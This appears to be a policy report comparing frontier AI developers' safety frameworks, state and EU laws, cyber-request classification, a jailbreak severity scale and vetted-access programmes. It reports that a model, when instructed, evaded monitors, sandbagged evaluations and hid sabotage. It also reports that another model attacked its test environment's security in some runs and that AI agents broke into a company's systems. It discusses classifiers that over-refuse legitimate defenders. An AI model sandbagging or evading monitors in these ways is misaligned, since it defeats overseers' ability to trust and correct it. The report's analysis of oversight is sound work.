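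| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | In judging whether safeguards are proportionate, and in decisions on open release | The estimate of how much risk a release adds |
| Meta (2025) | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Alongside risk in development and release decisions | Whether the help a model gives is still unique |

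### Where benefit comes in

OpenAI's release test does not take a model's benefits into account. A model that has crossed a threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In principle this is a fixed ceiling on risk, of the kind Koessler and colleagues recommend, but nobody outside the company knows how much risk it allows.

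Anthropic comes closer to the net-value rule. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its policy gives no method for weighing benefits against risks. When Anthropic defends a decision partly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, it must also discuss the benefits of continuing, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Those benefits are real, but Anthropic could claim them for almost any release that kept it at the frontier.

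Google DeepMind allows lower security for a model's parameters if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. It also limits the security it recommends for models with dangerous hacking skills, partly to avoid hindering innovation. In its 2026 report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum expects companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

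### What happens if a rival goes first

All four developers let their rivals' behaviour affect their own standards, though in different ways. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they are.

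Google DeepMind sets fewer conditions. It can conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. The company measures a model's ability against a world without generative AI, but it can count existing models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model could therefore be far over the capability threshold and still be judged acceptable to release.

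Anthropic made the biggest change. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment in its earlier policies to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

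Anthropic promises to delay to meet those stricter standards in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The most likely situation is probably a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not. In that case, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals do, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

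Anthropic's argument has some force, because a company that stops alone gives up its influence and may not reduce the total risk. But the same argument supports a rule that binds every developer, as Anthropic accepts. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate.

### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they organise decisions about them. For each company on each criterion, it published a score, the supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

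Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

| | Median score | Score from combining every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Most companies could improve their governance quickly by copying what other companies already do. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Risk analysis is harder to improve. A company that adopted all of the best practices found among the twelve would still score only 39% on it, possibly because nobody has worked out how to do it well.

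The most common gaps in these documents would matter a great deal to a government relying on them. Most companies scored near zero for promising to look for dangers they had not already listed, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their plans for AI systems escaping human control mostly described research. For big decisions such as pausing development, companies tended to write that they "may consider" acting, often without making clear who would decide.

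The scores depend on what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had led the work that defined that ideal. The study also measured what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careless company with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one with a brief policy. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite. Still, a regulator can enforce only what a company has written, so low scores are a serious problem for laws that rely on these policies.

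### A test of the highest level

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The safeguards would have to reduce the risk sufficiently during development as well as after release. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

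Sixteen months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. By 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold, but some work on Astra was continuing under stricter security. OpenAI added that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework, which it promised to revise.

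OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient under the Preparedness Framework. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI cited test results and new safeguards in support of that judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitors that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

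These are real improvements, and OpenAI lost time and money to the delay. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computation used by the activity it covered. But the announcement did not give a minimum acceptable refusal rate. If 8.5% of requests get past the model's refusals, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring, so the overall chance should be lower, but the refusal rate alone is not enough to calculate how much lower.

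OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more likely to misbehave without such instructions. Even so, the finding bears directly on OpenAI's case, because the monitors had become less reliable just as the company was relying on them more.

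OpenAI's framework does not settle whether the company followed it. OpenAI slowed down and strengthened its safeguards before release. In *Path to Astra*, it described what safeguards for a Critical model must do, which may count as specifying the standard. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra in early August, when it began to treat the model as possibly Critical, until it had written that standard down. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued in 2025 that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so were a weak commitment.

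The same company measured the danger, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. OpenAI's leaders may reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, weeks before the company had to judge Astra. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

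Another problem is that OpenAI's scale stops at Critical, so models already rated Critical can get better at hacking without crossing another threshold that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating as its predecessor, although Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company in about a third of the time.

### Laws that supervise the developer's limit

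Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have required big developers to have such a policy, but have mostly let each developer set its own limit.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, though the developer can argue otherwise and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

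Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each serious risk, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the developer must set acceptance criteria. These are normally risk tiers, which must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. At least one tier must be above any the model has already reached. The developer must explain why a model that meets its criteria poses an acceptable risk, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model.

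OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

The Act imposes its own duty to reduce systemic risk, so the developer's finding isn't final. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model, have it withdrawn from the European market, or fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

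California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its protections against model theft, and how it handles risks from models used only inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessment.

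SB 53 requires developers to consider catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A chemical attack that killed 60 people with expert-level help from a model would count under the law but would fall well short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition. However, the law does not set an acceptable probability for such an attack.

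**New York.** The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The signed law requires developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report incidents faster than California requires. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

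| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
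| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the authorities withdraw a model under this law? | Yes | No | No |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum European fine is about $600 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. Delaying a popular model by a week could easily cost the developer more than the Californian fine. The state laws probably work more through embarrassment and the threat of investigation than through fines.

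### What supervision can and cannot do

Developers can rewrite a framework much faster than legislators can rewrite a law. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and twice revised its definition of automated research as staff found problems with it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on these models until 2026. Leaving the details to developers also means that the people writing them have seen the models.

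*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, argues that the law has a further advantage because it is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but people may come to harm if they wait. Under the law, companies disclose what they do and why, and government bodies check it. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar approaches.

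A company that sets its own limit can choose one that is easy to meet. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by more than five percentage points, while another promises to take appropriate steps if it finds a severe risk. The second promise is so vague that it is hard to see how the developer could break it. A law that only punishes companies for breaking their own promises therefore gives their lawyers a reason to make those promises vaguer. SB 53 counters this a little by banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the European code does more by requiring measurable tiers.

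Specific promises cause disputes as well. SaferAI's paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what violates a developer's framework under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking. It alleged that the company had left out safeguards that its framework required against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework lists the safeguards without that condition, but mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk.

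A developer may also have more than one framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework. The promises that outsiders read and score may therefore not be the ones a state can enforce.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they think California still has important choices to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

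A state's ability to check companies' claims depends on whom it can hire. One contributor to the report has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves are unsurprising in a small field, but companies can usually pay more than a state, and an official who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to challenge it.

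### Four ways to combine a government limit with a framework

A government that wants more control than California has could replace the developers' frameworks, set minimum requirements for them, approve them, or verify that developers follow them.

If a law replaces developers' own frameworks, officials write the thresholds and safeguards. Every developer then faces the same limit, and none can relax it to keep up with a rival. But officials have to get the details right for every model. Anthropic's staff needed several attempts to define one threshold for their own models, and a government would probably need more and take longer to correct mistakes.

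The government can set a floor, a minimum standard that developers may exceed, as the ban in the original RAISE Act would have done. Where the law applies, a floor addresses the race that Anthropic describes, because careful companies no longer have to choose between protecting the public and keeping up with careless ones. OpenAI could still lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but not below the floor. Some developers might treat the minimum as all they need to do, so a low floor could lead stricter companies to weaken their safeguards.

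A floor is easiest to enforce where tests are cheap and give clear results, as they are for some kinds of hacking. A government could, for instance, bar general release unless a skilled team with a fixed budget had tried and failed to bypass the safeguards and make the model complete a chosen attack. For biology, which has no comparable test, a legislature could copy Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Somebody would still have to decide whether an argument was strong enough.

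Under an approval system, a regulator accepts or rejects each developer's framework. The government can then refuse a lax limit without writing a better one, and companies can keep different methods. However, the regulator needs staff who can find the weak step in a long technical argument, and it may approve a looser limit for a more persuasive company. It also shares the blame if an approved framework fails. The EU goes part of the way by requiring developers to justify their criteria to an office that can demand changes, though it does not license frameworks in advance. Several American proposals would go further and make approval a legal requirement.

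Verification is the least intrusive approach, and California already has it, while New York will. Inspectors check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported the results honestly and kept its safeguards running. This would catch a company that quietly abandoned its policy, but not one whose policy was too weak to begin with.

A government can use different approaches for different dangers. It could set a minimum standard for hacking risks, require approval of developers' frameworks for biological weapons risks, and rely on verification alone for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. It would need verification in every case, because neither a minimum standard nor an approved framework protects people if the developer doesn't follow it.

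## Deciding which uses are blocked and who gets full access

A developer has to turn any limit into product settings that determine which requests the model refuses and from whom. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products with different settings. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted partners who defend important software.

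When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8 averaged 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), while Mythos Preview scored about 10. It also reports that Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real open-source software with its safeguards off, but only 1% with them on. The safety of handing over requests therefore depends on the older model's own safeguards.

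### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5 should do | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it | Attackers gain far more than defenders |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its defences | Block it until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users | Professionals do this daily, but it imitates a real attack |
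| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services a company exposes to the internet | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Defenders tend to gain more than attackers |
| Benign | Repairing a flaw that somebody has already found | Allow it | It improves security and is very hard to abuse |

Defenders also do some of the prohibited things. Anthropic accepts that they regularly practise evading antivirus software, but it blocks such requests because the potential harm is high and attackers do the same. Whether a high-risk dual-use request is acceptable depends on who is doing the work and whether the system's owner has agreed to it. A classifier can't reliably determine either from the text of a request, since anyone can claim to have permission.

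Finding flaws was the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, because attackers could find those anyway. It wanted to block searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts can identify. This approach judges marginal risk against a baseline that includes rivals' current models. Its drawback is that defenders get no help from Fable 5 with the flaws they are least able to find without it. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until it has been found.

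Fable 5.1, the next version, has a simpler rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it may look for flaws but may not write exploits for them. Some dual-use work still goes to an Opus model, including penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). A classifier can probably distinguish a request for an exploit from a request for a code review more easily than it can distinguish a hard flaw from an easy one.

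### The safety margin

No classifier sorts every request correctly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes it harder to disguise a harmful one. Moving from setting A to setting B in the invented classifier example is the same kind of choice. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

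The margin also makes some jailbreaks less dangerous. When the classifier blocks a wide band of harmless requests as well as harmful ones, a prompt that gets slightly past it may unlock nothing worse than routine defensive work. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Without the margin, the same prompt would unlock something harmful. Anthropic worries more about narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and most about universal ones, which unlock a class of dangerous behaviours.

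A few figures on how often the safeguards intervene are public. Tech Jacks Solutions relayed Anthropic's early finding that Fable 5 switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and remarked that this figure is of little use to people whose work tends to trigger a switch. If security staff accounted for 2% of sessions and the classifier interrupted all of those sessions, they would add only two percentage points to the average. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

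Later figures show big improvements, but they are percentage reductions, so a regulator can't tell from them how many harmless requests the model still blocks. In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut how often Fable 5 switched models over biology by about 85%. With Fable 5.1, people using the company's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards.

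The 60% figure also combines two effects. A developer can reduce blocking by making its classifier more accurate or by deciding to allow more, and Anthropic says that part of the reduction came from letting Fable 5.1 look for flaws. A regulator should ask for the two effects separately, because better accuracy gives users more benefit without reducing safety, whereas a looser rule may sacrifice some safety.

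Users can't complain about a block they don't notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would silently redirect some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model, which Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page safety document. After a backlash from researchers, the company made the switches visible. Silent switching might make it harder for attackers to find the boundary, but it also leaves honest users thinking that a worse answer is the model's best. A government could require companies to notify users of a switch, which would add very little burden.

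### Scoring jailbreaks

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A government therefore needs a way to tell which ones matter. With partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

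- **capability gain**, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- **breadth**, or how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works for
- **ease of weaponisation**, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **discoverability**, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it, so adding points multiplies the danger. If every point tripled the danger, two extra points would make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous. This matches how the factors combine, since a jailbreak that is twice as powerful and works on twice as many targets is about four times as dangerous. The exception is that a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is level 0 whatever its other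 scores.

Nobody may lower the calculated level, but whoever applies the scale may raise it, for example because a narrow and unreliable technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or because the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, the jailbreak would have given attackers a new capability, assuming no other tool could have found it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would provide no capability gain and the jailbreak would be at level 0.

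That is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but as a measure of public danger it has the same weakness as any moving baseline. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would fall towards level 0 just as the public became less safe. Discoverability can change even faster, because a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential may score zero, then get the full score as soon as somebody posts it online. Scores should therefore be dated, and a regulator should also ask what the level would be if the technique leaked.

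### Who should own the scale

A government could attach duties to the levels, such as requiring a developer to report a level 3 jailbreak within a day and, at level 4, to restrict the affected ability until it has a fix. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe kind.

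The rule against lowering a level is worth copying, because a developer about to lose sales will easily find reasons why its case is special. But the rule constrains only the last step, so a developer that wanted a low level could still give its jailbreak a low score for capability gain at the start.

This is part of a broader objection that a developer wrote the scale by which others would judge its failures. Anthropic already uses the scale's vocabulary to vouch for its products, reporting that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the arrangement to software companies scoring their own flaws. Its author would prefer an independent organisation to run the scale, such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The founding members of that project include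 the author, as the article discloses, and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so it would be only partly independent.

Changing who owns the scale wouldn't settle what it should measure. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale, which bases 40% of the score on how many developers and models a technique affects. A jailbreak that worked only on the world's most capable model would lose most of that 40%, even though it might be the most dangerous one in existence.

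Software security had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies based their repair deadlines on these ratings. According to Resilient Cyber, the government's cybersecurity agency abandoned that practice because the basic score didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected machine. Anthropic's scale similarly leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to. A technique that is only a nuisance in a customer service chatbot could cause an emergency in a system that controls live servers.

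It would therefore be better for a government to use the levels to prioritize investigations than to trigger automatic bans. Its own testers should also score capability gain against a published baseline of tools and models that count as already available, because the score depends most on that baseline and a developer has the most to gain from distorting it.

### Vetting the users

Trusted access tries to establish who is making a request and with what authority, which the request itself leaves out. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

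If only 200 organisations can have a model, this is a good way to choose them, because one repair to widely used software protects everybody who installs it. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and 200 is at most 0.2% of that.

OpenAI planned from early on to give more users access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned access for thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and was putting less emphasis on restricting what models do and more on verifying who uses them. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers with published requirements.

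| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Paid plan and identity check |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank payments | 25 users; the US government helps review each applicant |
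| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work similar to Anthropic's first tier | Ordinary safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Separate approval and stronger checks |

A user's access tier can greatly affect how much help they get. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how its models handled requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests and the Daybreak Blue version completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI used that model to find over 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control, all in the core of one popular operating system. It also used the model to find a serious flaw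 in Chrome, which Google then fixed.

Vetting must establish that an applicant is competent and honest, and that thieves can't easily take over its account. For Red Team access, Anthropic asks a testing firm for proof such as a recognised accreditation. A company's own testers must confirm that somebody with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Applicants must also attest that they do background checks, control the devices their staff use and protect logins against phishing. These precautions matter because the NCSC found that attackers already buy model access from illegal resellers. An account that gave access to a model with fewer safeguards would be worth much more to them.

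Even a good background check can't predict what somebody will do later, so Anthropic also monitors use. By default it retains participants' data for this purpose, which may be a problem for a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality. Anthropic lets some organisations opt out and is building a system that would keep the records on the customer's side.

Another approach is to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, without being able to give the model other instructions. This is much safer than direct access and reaches organisations with no security experts. It still carries some risk, because anyone can hold a copy of open-source code, and a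 flaw in one copy is usually present in the others.

### Who misses out

Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier at either company, so they can't write exploits with the best models even to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI also doesn't reduce refusals on its newest models for Daybreak Blue members, so these researchers have to use older models for sensitive work.

Small firms can apply for higher tiers but find it harder to qualify. A testing firm without a well-known accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply evidence of recent work, so a talented newcomer with one employee would not qualify. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. A firm could lose clients while it waits if its competitors already have the model.

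Foreign defenders' access depends partly on American officials. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the company was working with the US government to widen access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing applicants, including the risk that someone could force them to hand over access, and says Anthropic will be more cautious with those who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Both precautions are reasonable, but honest defenders lose out because of the laws of the country they work in. They still benefit when a Glasswing partner repairs Linux, but that doesn't fix flaws in, say, a Kenyan bank's own payment software.

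An organisation may also not realise it needs access until an attack has begun. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which, though quick for ordinary business, is slow during an attack.

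The rules have at least become clearer. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions complained that Anthropic had published no criteria for Glasswing and no way to apply, so outsiders could not judge whether its choices were fair. Applicants to the new programme can read the requirements and reapply seven days after a refusal. However, existing Glasswing members move into the top tier without new approval for current models, and Anthropic keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

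A government could make access fairer without choosing the users itself. It could require developers to decide on access requests by a deadline, give written reasons and allow appeals to someone outside the company. It could also certify defenders once and require every developer to accept the certificate, with an emergency version for organisations under attack. Anthropic already accepts accreditation under two official schemes, Britain's CHECK and America's FedRAMP. A shared certificate would save small firms a lot of paperwork, but one mistaken approval would give the wrong user access to every developer's models.

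### Access for biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An August update let through most everyday questions about health and education, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, Opus 5.

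These subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might ask a model for help with the same step.

Drug researchers may be losing a lot of useful help. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to specific targets in the body, an early step in developing many medicines. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10–15% normally. Someone who asks Fable 5.1 for similar help gets an Opus model instead, so the loss depends on how much worse Opus is at designing these proteins.

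Both companies have begun to offer biologists trusted access. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it released Mythos 5.1. Vetted organisations can apply to use OpenAI's main models for biology through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI's *Request access* explains that the company reserves GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, for eligible institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which the company works with selected developers and governments on defences against biological threats.

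OpenAI's terms for biology research resemble the stricter cyber tiers. The research must fit the institution's mission, someone there must be responsible for insider threats, and the institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. There is no individual tier like Daybreak Blue. That is probably less unfair than it would be in cybersecurity, because most serious biology is done in institutions, whereas people working alone find many software flaws.

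### Tiers run by a regulator

All these programmes leave the final decision about access mainly to the developer, with some involvement from the US government. Toh and Jain (2026) propose giving that decision to regulators in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which divides AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could anonymously use the least capable systems, which are for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger systems, with stricter checks as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and the operator would record what they did.

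A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious mistakes would be in its field, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any one of these four factors indicates, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by marketing it to schools. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each system's tier and that an international standards body publish the criteria. Applicants would then face the same conditions whichever developer they chose.

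The scheme's weakness is how it treats benefit. Fable 5 is a frontier model, and a good safety record widens access only within a tier, so on a literal reading only vetted organisations could use it, however well its safeguards worked. The public would lose the model's help with ordinary programming and writing because of what hackers could do with it. Anthropic avoided that loss by giving the public and the vetted partners different parts of the same model's abilities.

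A regulator could keep Toh and Jain's independent certification but apply it to the finished product, including its safeguards, instead of the underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could then belong to different tiers. If somebody found a critical jailbreak in Fable 5, the regulator could move Fable 5 into Mythos 5's tier until Anthropic fixed the problem.

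## Government review before release, by agreement

A regulator would need legal authority to move products between tiers, and the US has no law that grants it. The US government has mostly relied on agreements in which developers let officials examine a model before release and sometimes accept limits on who gets it. An agreement takes weeks instead of years, and a developer may show officials confidential material that it would resist disclosing in a public hearing. But a developer will accept only terms it prefers to the consequences of refusing.

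### The testing agreements

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with NIST, the standards agency that houses the American testing centre. The agreements gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not include every frontier developer, though others joined later, and they did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

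A government learns about a model this way but has no power to decide anything about it. If testers find a way past the safeguards, they can tell the developer, which will often want to fix the problem before launch. But the developer can release the model anyway if it thinks the problem is minor.

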